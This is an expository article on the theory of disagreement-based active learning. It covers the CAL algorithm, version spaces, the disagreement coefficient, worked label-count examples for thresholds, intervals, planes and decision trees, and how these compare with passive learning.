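# Label complexity theory of disagreement-based active learning

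## Learning when each label has a price

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm is given unlabelled cases and chooses which of them to have labelled. A case might be a web page, and its label "news" or "not news". In passive learning, which is more common, the algorithm learns from a random sample of cases that someone has labelled. Disagreement-based active learning is one family of active methods, in which the algorithm requests a label only when rules that fit all the earlier labels disagree about the case. Label complexity theory studies how many labels such an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy, and how this compares with the number needed with random sampling.

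The number of labels matters because each one takes a person's time. In the web page example, which comes from *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014), a crawler can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read a page to decide whether it is news. Speech can take even longer to label. According to figures in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), marking the words in a recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking the phonemes can take 400 times as long, which is nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

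Human answers are also scarce when the goal is to learn a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and is used in training to shape a system's behaviour. Developers can fit such a rule to human feedback, such as people's choices between two outcomes, but several rules can fit the same choices. If people have compared tidy rooms with untidy ones, a rule that penalises dirt and a rule that penalises visible dirt may both match every choice so far and disagree only about a room with dirt under the rug. Each is a candidate reward extension, meaning that it fits the feedback already given and assigns values to situations the feedback did not cover. A question about the rug would eliminate one of the two rules, while a question about another spotless room would eliminate neither. Because people can answer only so many questions, it is useful to know how many well-chosen ones are enough.

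### Cases, hypotheses and error

The theory uses the standard model of statistical learning. Cases x come from a set X, labels y are +1 or −1, and an unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y) independently of one another. A hypothesis h is a rule that gives every case a label. The learner chooses from a hypothesis class H, fixed in advance. The error rate of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case:

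err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

The symbol ν denotes the lowest error rate that the class H allows. The learner does not know P, so it cannot calculate err(h) and has to rely on a finite number of labels. Its goal is therefore to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ν + ε. With ε = 0.001, the returned hypothesis may make up to one more mistake per thousand cases than the best hypothesis. With δ = 0.05, the procedure may fail up to one time in twenty, for example because of an unlucky draw of cases.

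In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H labels every case correctly, so ν = 0 and a learner can permanently discard a hypothesis after a single contradicting label. The agnostic setting does not make this assumption. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) allow for errors from any source: the class may not contain the true rule, the labels may be partly random, or an adversary may have tampered with them. They point out that the best hypothesis in the class may get a queried case wrong, so a learner that discards hypotheses after one error risks losing it.

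Larger classes generally take more labels. Most classes of interest are infinite, so the usual measure of size is the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of k cases if its hypotheses produce all 2^k possible labellings of the set, and d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds on a line, where the hypothesis h_w labels x as + if x ≥ w and as − otherwise, have d = 1. They can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b, no threshold labels a as + and b as −. Intervals, which label points inside as + and points outside as −, have d = 2. They produce all four labellings of two points but can't label three points +, −, + in order.

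For passive learning in the realizable setting, the number of labels follows from a short argument, which Cano, Rafieian and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, give for a finite class. Take a hypothesis with error above ε. The probability that it agrees with one random labelled case is less than 1 − ε, and that it agrees with n of them less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains at most |H| such bad hypotheses. So the probability that any of them survives all n labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). Set this equal to δ and solve:

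n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With that many random labels, every hypothesis that fits them has error at most ε, except with probability δ. The factor 1/ε makes this number large, because a rule that errs once in a thousand cases takes about a thousand random cases, on average, to contradict. For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln|H|, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the number of labels as proportional to d times a polynomial in 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

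### Who supplies the cases

Settles distinguishes three active learning protocols by where the cases to be labelled come from. With synthesised queries (called membership queries in the older literature), the algorithm can construct any case and request its label. This protocol gives the algorithm the most freedom, but it can work badly with human labellers. When Baum and Lang tried it on handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images their algorithm constructed were unrecognisable hybrids of several symbols. This problem does not arise when the label comes from an experiment. In 2004, King and colleagues used synthesised queries to direct a laboratory robot in experiments on yeast metabolism, where the label was whether a mutant strain grew. Running the cheapest experiment each time would have cost three times as much in materials, and running random experiments a hundred times as much.

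In the stream protocol, cases arrive one at a time from P, and the algorithm decides immediately whether to request each label. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) called this selective sampling in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. Earlier formal models had treated drawing a labelled example as a single step. Cohn et al. separated drawing the case from requesting its label, and observed that drawing the case often takes far less time or money. Their algorithm, now known as CAL, requests a label only if two hypotheses that fit all the labels so far disagree about the case.

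The pool protocol gives the algorithm a large collection of unlabelled cases at the start and lets it pick from them in any order. Hanneke and Yang (2014) use this model in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* and note that their results also hold for streams. In both protocols, the labeller sees only cases that really occur. This restriction makes the learner somewhat less powerful. Balcan and colleagues remark that synthesised queries can quickly locate a separating plane in a high-dimensional space, while a learner that can request labels only for observed cases cannot do so if the distribution puts no cases near the plane.

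### What the count includes

The label complexity of an algorithm is the number of labels sufficient for it to return a hypothesis with error at most ν + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hanneke and Yang study the minimax label complexity, which is the smallest number of labels n for which some algorithm meets this goal on every distribution in a given family, such as all realizable distributions. An upper bound on the label complexity of CAL leaves open whether another algorithm could use fewer labels. A lower bound on the minimax label complexity shows that every algorithm needs at least that many labels on the worst distributions in the family, but may need fewer on others.

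Label complexity does not count unlabelled cases. Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible supply of them, and expect the number that their own methods use to be "quite large indeed". This seems harmless for web pages, but elsewhere it can hide a large need for unlabelled data. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) constructs an example in which the cases that make a fast search possible have total probability τ, which may be tiny. The learner needs on the order of 1/τ unlabelled cases to find them, or about a million if τ is one in a million. With fewer, the number of labels it needs goes back up to the order of 1/ε.

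### Finding a threshold on the unit interval

The class of thresholds is the standard example of what a learner can gain by choosing which cases to label. The cases are uniform on [0, 1], and there is no noise. Every case below some unknown point w* has the label −, and every other case has the label +.

A passive learner draws n random cases with their labels. The labels place w* above the largest negative case and no higher than the smallest positive one, and any threshold in that gap fits the data. A threshold with error above ε can fit the data only if no case fell within ε of w* on the left, or none within ε on the right. Each of these has probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the probability of failure is at most 2e^(−εn), and n = (1/ε) ln(2/δ) labels are enough. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 3,689 labels, where 1/ε contributes a factor of 1,000 and the confidence term ln(2/δ)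 contributes a factor of about 3.7.

A learner that can choose its queries first asks for the label of 0.5. If the answer is +, the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; if the answer is −, the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can contain w*, so k queries leave an interval of length 2^(−k), and log2(1/ε) queries, rounded up, reduce the length to at most ε. For ε = 0.001 the logarithm is 9.97, so the learner needs ten queries, which leave an interval of length 1/1,024. The calculation has no δ because nothing in it is random.

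This version uses synthesised queries and relies on the uniform distribution, under which the length of an interval equals its probability. Dasgupta's 2011 survey, *Two faces of active learning*, describes a version for pools that doesn't need a uniform distribution. The learner draws m unlabelled cases and sorts them. Their hidden labels are a run of − followed by a run of +, and only the point of change is unknown. It has m + 1 possible positions, so binary search finds it with log2(m + 1) labels, rounded up. For m = 3,689 that is 12 labels. The learner can then infer the other 3,677, which gives it exactly the same guarantee as the passive learner, which needed all 3,689 labels.

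Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of labels passive learning needs by ten, but adds only three or four queries to the binary search. At an error of one in a million, Dasgupta compares a million labels for passive learning with about 20 for binary search. Active learning is said to give exponential savings when its label complexity grows with log(1/ε) while passive learning's grows with 1/ε.

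Binary search needs few labels, but one wrong label can ruin the result. If w* is 0.7 and the labeller wrongly answers + to the first query, at 0.5, the search moves into the left half and never leaves it. Every later answer is a correct −, so the interval shrinks towards 0.5 and the learner ends up with an error of about 0.2, two hundred times the target ε. One wrong label would hardly affect a passive learner that picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on 3,689 random cases. Balcan and colleagues started from this weakness of binary search and asked whether exponential savings in labels were possible without any assumption about how the noise arises.

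Results on real data are less dramatic than the gap between 12 and 3,689 in the threshold example. In an experiment Settles reports, an active learner had to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, and it queried the posts it was least certain about. After 30 labels its accuracy was 0.810, a useful gain over the 0.730 for random sampling. Hanneke notes that in many other applications active methods brought no benefit, and that some did worse than passive learning. Such failures might mean that the algorithms were poor, or that no algorithm could have done better on those problems. It is hard to tell which from experiments alone, and this is Hanneke's main argument for having a theory.

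### From 1994 to the 2014 monograph

The idea of querying only where the answer is still open goes back to work on neural networks around 1990. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* describes a "region of uncertainty" and a learner that requests examples only from it. In 1994, Cohn and colleagues gave the idea the form that later theory adopted, but only for noise-free labels. According to Hanneke and Yang, Dasgupta's 2005 paper gave the first general analysis of label complexity for arbitrary hypothesis classes, again without noise. A year later, Balcan and colleagues published A² (for "Agnostic Active"), a robust relative of CAL and, as far as they knew, the first active learning algorithm to assume only that the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In 2007, Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, which now appears in most bounds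 for these algorithms, and Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni proposed a second agnostic algorithm. Hanneke brought this work together in a 2014 monograph, where he describes the disagreement-based approach as mature and well understood but notes that it sometimes requests more labels than it needs.

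## The CAL algorithm

The version space V, on which CAL bases its queries, is the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every label seen so far. It starts as the whole class, and labels can only remove hypotheses from it. Its region of disagreement contains the cases on which at least two of its members differ:

DIS(V) = {x ∈ X : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h, h′ in V}.

Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds on [0, 1] and the labeller has answered − at 0.2 and + at 0.7. The version space then holds the thresholds above 0.2 and up to 0.7, which disagree only about cases between those two points. Asking about 0.9 would be a waste, because they all label it +. Similarly, suppose each hypothesis is a straight line in the plane with + on one side and − on the other. If three cases labelled − form a triangle, every line that fits them has the whole triangle on its − side, so a new case inside the triangle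 must also be −.

Cohn and colleagues used the probability of this region, P(DIS(V)), to measure how much a learner can still gain from labels of random cases. A label changes the version space only if its case lies in the region. When P(DIS(V)) has fallen to 0.01, 99 in 100 of a passive learner's labels are for cases whose labels it could have worked out. P(DIS(V)) is also an upper bound on the learner's error when the correct hypothesis is in V, because any other hypothesis in V can differ from it only inside DIS(V).

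### The steps and why the inferred labels are correct

Write V_m for the version space after m cases. CAL runs as follows.

1. Set V_0 = H.
2. Draw the next unlabelled case, x_m.
3. If x_m lies in DIS(V_(m−1)), request its label y_m and keep only the hypotheses with h(x_m) = y_m. These form V_m.
4. If x_m lies outside DIS(V_(m−1)), give it the label on which all the hypotheses in V_(m−1) agree, and set V_m = V_(m−1).
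5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of cases is reached, then output any hypothesis in the final version space.

This stopping rule follows Hsu's *Algorithms for Active Learning* (2010). The version of CAL in Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv's *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) instead stops after using up a fixed budget of labels.

In the realizable setting, every label that CAL infers in step 4 is correct. The proof is by induction. Let h* be a hypothesis in H that labels every case correctly. It belongs to V_0, which is the whole class. Suppose it belongs to V_(m−1). If CAL requests the label of x_m, the answer is h*(x_m), so h* stays in the version space. If CAL does not request the label, all members of V_(m−1), including h*, agree about x_m, so the inferred label is h*(x_m), which is the true label. The version space does not change,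 so h* is still in it.

V_m is therefore exactly the set of hypotheses that a passive learner would have left after receiving all m labels. CAL thus has the same guarantee as the passive learner for the same number of cases, but requests only the labels it could not infer. It never needs more labels than the passive learner on the same cases, and how many fewer it needs depends on the hypothesis class and the distribution of cases.

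The proof fails if no hypothesis in H is correct, and CAL cannot detect this. Hsu points out that CAL requests a label only when some remaining hypothesis fits either answer, so no answer can empty the version space. He calls the assumption of a perfect hypothesis a potential "self-fulfilling delusion". Suppose the true rule labels cases between 0.4 and 0.6 as + and all others as −, while H contains only thresholds. The best threshold labels everything − and has error 0.2. If the first case above 0.4 falls at 0.5, the labeller answers +, and CAL infers + for everything to the right. It never requests the label at 0.8, which would have exposed the mistake. From then on it queries only to the left of 0.5, where the labels match a threshold at 0.4. It ends up near that threshold, with an error of 0.4, even though all the labels it holds fit perfectly. With uniformly distributed cases, this failure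 occurs in one run out of three. A passive learner would soon find that no threshold fits its labels.

### Testing for disagreement with two fits

Most classes contain infinitely many hypotheses, so a program can't store the version space as a list. Hsu shows how to run CAL without such a list. Let Z be the set of labelled cases so far, and let x be the new case. The program tries to find a hypothesis that fits Z with x labelled +, and then one that fits Z with x labelled −. It requests the label only if both attempts succeed.

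The test is equivalent to checking whether x lies in DIS(V). If both attempts succeed, the two hypotheses fit Z, so both are in the version space, and they disagree about x. Conversely, if two members of the version space disagree about x, one labels it + and the other −, so both attempts succeed. When only one attempt succeeds, CAL infers the label used in that attempt. In the realizable setting, at least one attempt always succeeds because h* fits the true labels.

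CAL can therefore use any method that finds a hypothesis consistent with a set of labels. For linear separators, which divide the space with a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, each fit is a linear program, a standard problem with efficient solvers. Inferred labels remove no hypotheses, so CAL can keep the set Z small by leaving them out and fitting only the cases whose labels it requested.

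Running the two fits is much easier than describing the region of disagreement directly, as an example with rectangles shows. Suppose each hypothesis labels points + inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and − everywhere else. Cohn and colleagues noted that known negative cases cut nicks into the corners of the region of disagreement, which makes it awkward to represent exactly even in two dimensions. The two fits need only the smallest rectangle B around the known positive cases. The fit with x labelled − succeeds if x is outside B, and the fit with x labelled + succeeds if B can be stretched to include x without taking in a known negative case. Before the first positive case arrives, both fits succeed for every new point, since a rectangle can contain just that point. Hanneke uses this situation to show that the region of disagreement does not always shrink.

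Both fits have to be exact. If a hypothesis that labels x as − exists but the program fails to find it, CAL infers + without requesting the label. The inferred label may be wrong, and later steps will not correct it. This is a serious restriction for neural networks, because training can fail to fit a set of labels even when some setting of the weights would fit them.

### Counting queries for a threshold

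For thresholds with uniform cases, we can calculate the expected number of queries almost exactly. After m cases, CAL has determined all m labels, so the region of disagreement is the gap between the nearest case to the left of the true threshold w* and the nearest case to the right. CAL queries the next case only if it falls in this gap, that is, only if it is closer to w* than every earlier case on its side.

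The chance of this follows from symmetry. Consider the first m + 1 cases together. The closest one on the right of w* is equally likely to be any of them, so it is the newest with probability 1/(m + 1), apart from the small chance that no case lies on the right at all. The same is true on the left, so CAL queries the new case with probability of about 2/(m + 1). For w* = 1/2 the exact value is

(2 − 2^(−m))/(m + 1).

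This equals 1 for the first case, 0.75 for the second and about 0.02 after 100 cases. Adding it up over n cases gives an expected total very close to

2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − 2 ln 2.

For n = 10,000 this is 19.58 − 1.39, or about 18 labels. CAL requests roughly nine of them in the first 100 cases and the other nine over the remaining 9,900. On the 3,689 cases of the earlier example, CAL would request about 16 labels on average, compared with 12 for binary search.

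Binary search over a pool of 10,000 cases needs at most 14 labels. It needs fewer than CAL because it can pick the middle of the gap each time, while CAL queries the first case that falls in the gap, even if that case lies close to one end and eliminates few thresholds. For large n, CAL's label count grows like 2 ln n and binary search's like 1.44 ln n, so CAL needs about 39% more. That is a modest increase for a method that needs neither the whole pool in advance nor any special knowledge of thresholds. In other classes the increase can be larger, and more selective query rules try to avoid the extra labels.

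Wiener and colleagues relate the number of queries to the size of the version space compression set, the smallest part of the labelled sample that leaves the same version space as the whole. For a threshold, this set contains at most two cases, the nearest on each side. The cases CAL has queried always determine the version space alone, so CAL must have made at least as many queries as the set has cases. For rectangles with only negative cases so far, the set is the entire sample, because removing any one label would allow a tiny rectangle around that case. CAL must therefore have queried every case.

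They also prove that, with high probability, the number of queries is at most the largest size the compression set has had so far, times a factor that grows with the square of log m. The constants are so large that, for the threshold at 1/2 with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 17,000 labels, more than there are cases. So the bound describes how the number of queries grows with m but doesn't help predict the count of 18.

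### At most k − 1 queries for k hypotheses

If the class has only k hypotheses, CAL makes at most k − 1 queries, and the proof requires no probability. CAL queries a case only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree about it, so any answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so after k − 1 queries it is the only one left and CAL stops querying.

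The limit holds for every order of the cases and every distribution. A learner choosing between the two cleaning rules from the introduction would ask at most one question, if one of them is correct. With more hypotheses, the number of queries can depend heavily on the order. Suppose there are 1,024 thresholds in a row and the correct one is at the far right. If the cases arrive from left to right, one in each gap between neighbouring thresholds, each answer eliminates only one threshold and CAL makes all 1,023 queries. A binary search over the same cases would need ten queries.

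CAL may also stop requesting labels while several hypotheses remain. If two hypotheses differ only on examples that have probability zero, CAL never receives an example that distinguishes them. Their errors are equal as long as future examples come from the same distribution, but if the distribution changes, the choice between them could matter.

### The 1994 experiments with neural networks

Cohn and colleagues wanted to apply the idea to neural networks, where the hypotheses are all the rules that a network can represent with different connection weights. They couldn't compute the version space of such a class, so they needed an approximation. The obvious one was to train a single network and query the cases where its output was uncertain, which they defined as between 0.1 and 0.9. They found that this measures only that network's uncertainty and ignores other networks that would fit the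 same labels. In one example, the correct rule labeled points positive only inside two separate triangles, and the initial random sample contained no positive case from the right-hand one. The network confidently classified the whole right half as negative, and ten rounds of querying selected no points there.

Their alternative, the SG-network, trained two networks on the same labels. One was pushed towards the most specific rule that fit the labels, which labels as little of the input space + as possible, and the other towards the most general, which labels as much of it + as possible. To get the specific network, they added random background cases, arbitrarily labelled −, and reduced their influence as the network came to fit the real labels. The general network received background cases labelled +. The learner requested a label only where the two networks disagreed.

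If both networks fit all the labels, every case on which they disagree lies in the true region of disagreement. But they can also agree on cases in that region, where a third network that fits the labels would differ. Cohn and colleagues therefore recommended small batches of queries, so that later rounds could cover parts of the region that earlier ones had missed. Unlike CAL, this method does not guarantee that the networks label the unqueried cases correctly.

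They tested it on three tasks. In the triangle problem, networks trained on up to 150 selected examples did consistently better than networks trained on random examples, and also better than those that used the single-network rule, whose results were erratic. On another task, a threshold function with 25 real-valued inputs, they compared six runs of selective sampling with twelve of random sampling. The error with selected examples fell roughly exponentially until it dropped below 1.5%. According to the curves they fitted, reaching an error of 10% took about 109 selected examples or 196 random ones.

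They described this as an almost exponential improvement. Selecting examples clearly reduced the number needed, but the fits are weaker evidence about the shape of the curves. An exponential fit the selected runs very well (r² = 0.995), but it also fit the random runs nearly as well as the 1/m curve that theory predicts for them (0.981 against 0.987).

The remaining task, from engineering, was to predict whether a power system with given loads was secure or at risk of overload and brownout. Labelling an example required no human, but it meant solving a system of equations, which was slow. Cohn and colleagues started with 500 random examples and added 2,000 more in a single selected batch. The networks' error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for training on 2,500 random examples, a reduction of about an eighth. For a smaller batch of 300, they reported a reduction of 10.7%, but the error rates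 they printed, 5.47% and 5.17%, give only 5.5%.

These gains are much smaller than the one for a threshold on a line. A single large batch is a poor test of the method, since the learner can't use any of the 2,000 labels to choose the other queries. But Cohn and colleagues also saw that the method itself is limited in complex classes, where small errors can occur in so many places that the region of disagreement covers nearly the whole space until the learner already has a good rule. Selective sampling therefore starts to save labels only when little is left to learn.

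### Abstaining instead of asking

CAL's split between cases whose labels it can infer and cases it must query also solves a problem outside active learning. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Such a classifier can gain accuracy by reducing its coverage, the probability that it answers a random case. In the realizable setting it can be perfect, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer. To do this, it trains on m labelled cases and answers only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. As with CAL's inferred labels, a unanimous answer is correct because the version space contains the correct hypothesis.

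No other perfect classifier can answer more cases from the same data. If x lies in the region of disagreement, one hypothesis that fits the data labels it + and another labels it −. Either hypothesis could be correct, so any answer could be wrong. The best possible coverage is therefore 1 − P(DIS(V)).

CAL queries a case exactly when this classifier, trained on the cases so far, would abstain on it. The expected number of queries over n cases is therefore the sum of the expected abstention probabilities after 0, 1, …, n − 1 cases. If the classifier abstains with probability about c/m after m cases, CAL makes about c ln n queries. In the threshold example, c = 2. If the abstention probability falls only as 1/√m, the number of queries grows as 2√n, which is about 200 for 10,000 cases. If the probability stays at one half, CAL queries half of all cases.

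El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) used this connection as a proof method in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*. They showed that a fast rate for perfect selective classification carries over to stream-based active learning, and used existing results on abstention to derive exponential label savings that do not depend on which hypothesis is correct. This is useful because a learner does not know the correct hypothesis in advance, so a guarantee that depends on it may be impossible to evaluate before the labels are collected.

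With noisy labels, a classifier can't be guaranteed never to be wrong. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) gave a weaker guarantee that, under a condition on the noise, the classifier matches the performance of the best hypothesis in the class wherever it makes a prediction. The probability that it abstains shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. The strategy requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on noisy data, which can be computationally very hard, so they used a heuristic approximation in practice.

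## The disagreement coefficient and the bound on labels

The number of labels CAL requests depends on how quickly P(DIS(V)), the probability of the region of disagreement, falls as cases arrive. Passive learning theory bounds the error of each hypothesis that still fits the data, but it does not give this rate directly, because hypotheses with small errors can disagree about a large share of the cases. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large that share can be relative to the errors. Multiplying an error bound by θ bounds the chance of a query, and adding up these chances bounds the number of labels.

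### Close hypotheses that disagree almost everywhere

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random case differently. The ball of radius r around h contains every hypothesis in the class within that distance of h:

B(h, r) = {h′ ∈ H : P[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ r}.

Let h* be the correct hypothesis. The disagreement coefficient compares the probability of the ball's region of disagreement with the ball's radius, and takes the largest ratio over all radii above some r0:

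θ(r0) = max{1, sup over r > r0 of P(DIS(B(h*, r)))/r}.

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. Wiener and colleagues use this form. Hanneke's *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (2011) defines θ by the same ratio but omits the floor of 1, which matters only in trivial cases such as a class with a single hypothesis.

A small ball can have a large region of disagreement because a hypothesis's distance from h* measures only its own differences, while the region combines the differences of every hypothesis in the ball. Suppose a class contains h* and 100 other hypotheses, each differing from h* on 1% of cases. If they all differ from it on the same cases, the region has probability 0.01 and the ratio at r = 0.01 is 1. If each differs on a separate 1% of cases, the region covers everything and the ratio is 100. In the second case, CAL can't infer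 any labels while all the hypotheses remain, even though any of them would meet a target error of 0.01.

The number r0 sets the smallest radius that counts. If the target error is ε, any hypothesis within ε of h* is good enough, so it doesn't matter how these hypotheses disagree with one another. Label bounds therefore use θ(ε). This quantity never decreases as ε shrinks, and it is at most 1/ε because no probability exceeds 1. It is favorable for CAL if θ(ε) stays bounded as ε shrinks, and growth like 1/ε is the worst case.

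### Thresholds, intervals and separating planes

Suppose the cases are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct threshold is 0.7. A threshold at w differs from it only on the cases between w and 0.7, so its distance is |w − 0.7|. The ball of radius 0.1 contains the thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8. They disagree about the cases between those points, which have probability 0.2, so the ratio of probability to radius is 2. A ball of radius 0.5 would reach from 0.2 to 1.2, but the cases end at 1, so the region has probability 0.8 and the ratio is 1.6. The ratio is never above 2, and it equals 2 for every small enough radius. The same is true for every correct threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so θ = 2 for all of them.

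Intervals behave differently, because θ depends on which interval is correct. Let it be [0.4, 0.6], which has width w = 0.2.

1. Take a radius below w, such as 0.01. An interval in the ball must overlap the correct one, since an interval elsewhere would miss all 0.2 of the positive cases. Its left end can therefore be at most 0.01 from 0.4 and its right end at most 0.01 from 0.6. The region of disagreement consists of a strip of width 0.02 around each end, so it has probability 0.04 and the ratio is 4.
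2. Take a radius above w, such as 0.21. The ball now contains every interval of width 0.01, wherever it lies, because such an interval wrongly rejects at most 0.2 of the cases and wrongly accepts at most 0.01. These tiny intervals cover the whole of [0, 1], so the region has probability 1 and the ratio is 1/0.21, or about 4.8. As the radius falls towards 0.2, the ratio rises towards 5.

The coefficient here is 5. Hanneke shows that for an interval of width w it is max(4, 1/w), so θ = 4 for a width of 0.5 and θ = 1,000 for a width of 0.001. These values hold when ε is smaller than w. If ε is larger, only the calculation in step 2 applies, and θ(ε) = 1/ε.

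If the correct rule labels everything −, its interval is empty and w = 0. The ball of radius r then contains every interval of width at most r, so the region of disagreement has probability 1 for every r > 0. Therefore θ(ε) = 1/ε, and the learner never reaches the favourable range of radii, however small the target error.

The 1/w corresponds to the average number of labels CAL requests to find the first positive case, since, as with rectangles, it has to query every case until one arrives. With w = 0.001, this takes 1,000 labels on average. Afterwards only the two ends of the interval are in doubt, and CAL requests fewer than 20 further labels, on average, in a run of 100,000 cases. So θ can be large because the initial search takes many labels, even when the rest of the learning takes few.

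In higher dimensions, the standard example is a plane through the centre of a sphere in k dimensions, with cases spread uniformly over the surface. Hanneke reports that θ lies between (π/4)√k and π√k for k > 2, whichever plane is correct. Two planes at an angle φ disagree about a fraction φ/π of the sphere, so the ball of radius r contains the planes tilted by up to πr from the correct one. These planes disagree about the cases in a band around the correct plane, which for small r extends about πr on either side. In high dimensions, most of the surface lies close to any given plane through the centre, typically about 1/√k away. The share of cases in a band of fixed width therefore grows with √k, and so does θ. For k = 100, the share is about 25r, so θ is about 25, between Hanneke's limits of 7.9 and 31.4.

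Uniform distributions are rare in practice, so it matters how θ responds to other distributions. Hanneke gives several rules:

- If two distributions assign every set of cases probabilities within a factor c of each other, their coefficients differ by at most a factor c². An interval with θ = 4 under uniform cases therefore has θ of at most 16 if the density stays between 1/2 and 2.
- If the cases come from a mixture of two sources, θ is at most the sum of the coefficients for the two sources.
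- If the learner merges two classes that both contain h*, the new θ is at least the larger of the two old ones and at most their sum.

For linear separators that need not pass through the centre, Wiener and colleagues cite two general results from Hanneke's monograph. If the distribution of cases has a density, θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε. θ stays bounded if the density is also bounded and is zero outside a bounded region, and the correct separator passes through a point in that region where the density is continuous. In both results, the size of θ can depend on the correct separator, which the learner does not know.

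### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a case by a series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a cut-off, until it reaches a leaf that holds a label. Trees are widely used, but Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* that earlier work had shown only that θ is finite for trees on uniform continuous data. They measure the distance between two trees by the fraction of the n points in a data set on which the trees differ, and take θ to be the worst value over all the trees in the class. For trees of height at most t, they prove that θ grows no faster than (ln n)^t, and that in the worst case it grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(t−1).

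The upper bound relies on the assumptions that the points form a regular grid with whole-number coordinates and that no path from the root of the tree to a leaf tests the same feature twice.

A tree of height 2 on a grid with two features shows why the ban on repeated tests matters. Suppose the correct tree labels every point −. Without repeated tests, another tree can label a rectangle in one corner of the grid + by requiring both features to be small. If the grid is scaled to the unit square, a point (x, y) lies in such a rectangle of area r or less only if xy ≤ r, and the points that satisfy this have total area r(1 + ln(1/r)). Dividing by r gives a ratio of 1 + ln(1/r) for one corner, which grows only logarithmically as r shrinks. If the tree can test the same feature twice, it can pick out a single column, for instance by testing whether the first feature is at least 17 and then whether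 it is at least 18. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, each column contains a thousandth of the data, and the columns together cover all of it, so θ is at least 1,000, the square root of n. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that with k features and a height of at least 2, θ grows at least as fast as n^(1/k) on any data set of n distinct points.

The paper also shows that the grid assumption matters, using an example in which all n points lie on a diagonal, so that every feature of point i equals i. A tree can then isolate point i by requiring one feature to be at least i and another to be at most i. No path repeats a feature, yet every point is in the disagreement region of the ball of radius 1/n around the all-negative tree, so θ = n. Real data sets often have strongly correlated features, so the grid assumption may be the harder one to satisfy. The paper relaxes it somewhat by giving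 each grid point a weight between 1 and some λ. By Hanneke's rule for similar distributions, these weights raise θ by at most a factor of λ². Every grid point must still have positive weight, however, so the relaxation does not cover the diagonal example.

Even where both assumptions hold, the bound is useful only for shallow trees or enormous data sets. On n points, θ cannot exceed n, so a bound above n is uninformative. With a million points, (ln n)^3 is about 2,600, but (ln n)^6 is about 7 million. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combine their bound with a new algorithm that returns a tree with at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the best one. The number of labels the algorithm needs includes a term of order (ln n)^(2t+2). For trees of height 2 this is (ln n)^6, which falls below n only beyond about 24 million points, even ignoring the other factors in the bound. The result shows that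 the number of labels eventually becomes a tiny fraction of the data as n grows, but not at the sizes of most data sets.

The table lists the values of θ given so far. The values for intervals and thresholds hold when ε is small compared with the widths and distances involved.

| Hypotheses and cases | Correct hypothesis | θ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, uniform on [0, 1] | Any threshold inside (0, 1) | 2 |
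| Intervals, uniform on [0, 1] | Interval of width w | max(4, 1/w) |
| Intervals, uniform on [0, 1] | Empty interval | 1/ε |
| Planes through the centre, uniform on a sphere in k dimensions | Any plane | Between (π/4)√k and π√k |
| Trees of height t, n grid points, no repeated feature | Worst tree | At most of order (ln n)^t |
| Trees of height 2 or more, n distinct points, k features, repeats allowed | All-negative tree | At least of order n^(1/k) |
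| Trees without repeats, n points on a diagonal | All-negative tree | n |

### From error to the number of queries

The bound on CAL's label count follows from θ in four steps.

1. After m cases, CAL's version space V_m is the same as that of a passive learner with all m labels. By the standard result for passive learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in V_m has an error of at most r_m, where r_m is about (d ln m + ln(1/δ))/m.
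2. Because h* is never wrong, the error of a hypothesis equals its distance from h*. So V_m lies inside the ball B(h*, r_m).
3. A smaller set of hypotheses can't have a larger region of disagreement. So P(DIS(V_m)) is at most P(DIS(B(h*, r_m))), which by the definition of θ is at most θ·r_m. This is an upper limit on the chance that CAL queries the next case.
4. The expected number of queries over M cases is at most the sum of these chances. The terms (ln m)/m add up to about (ln M)²/2 and the terms 1/m to about ln M, so the total is about

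θ · [(d/2)(ln M)² + ln(1/δ) ln M].

CAL can stop when r_M reaches ε, which takes M cases, where M is of order d/ε up to a logarithmic factor. All the earlier radii are larger than ε, so the bound using θ(ε) applies at every step. For a fixed d, ln M is of order log(1/ε), and the label count is of order θ(ε)·d·log²(1/ε). If θ(ε) stays bounded, the label count grows as log²(1/ε), while passive learning's count grows with 1/ε.

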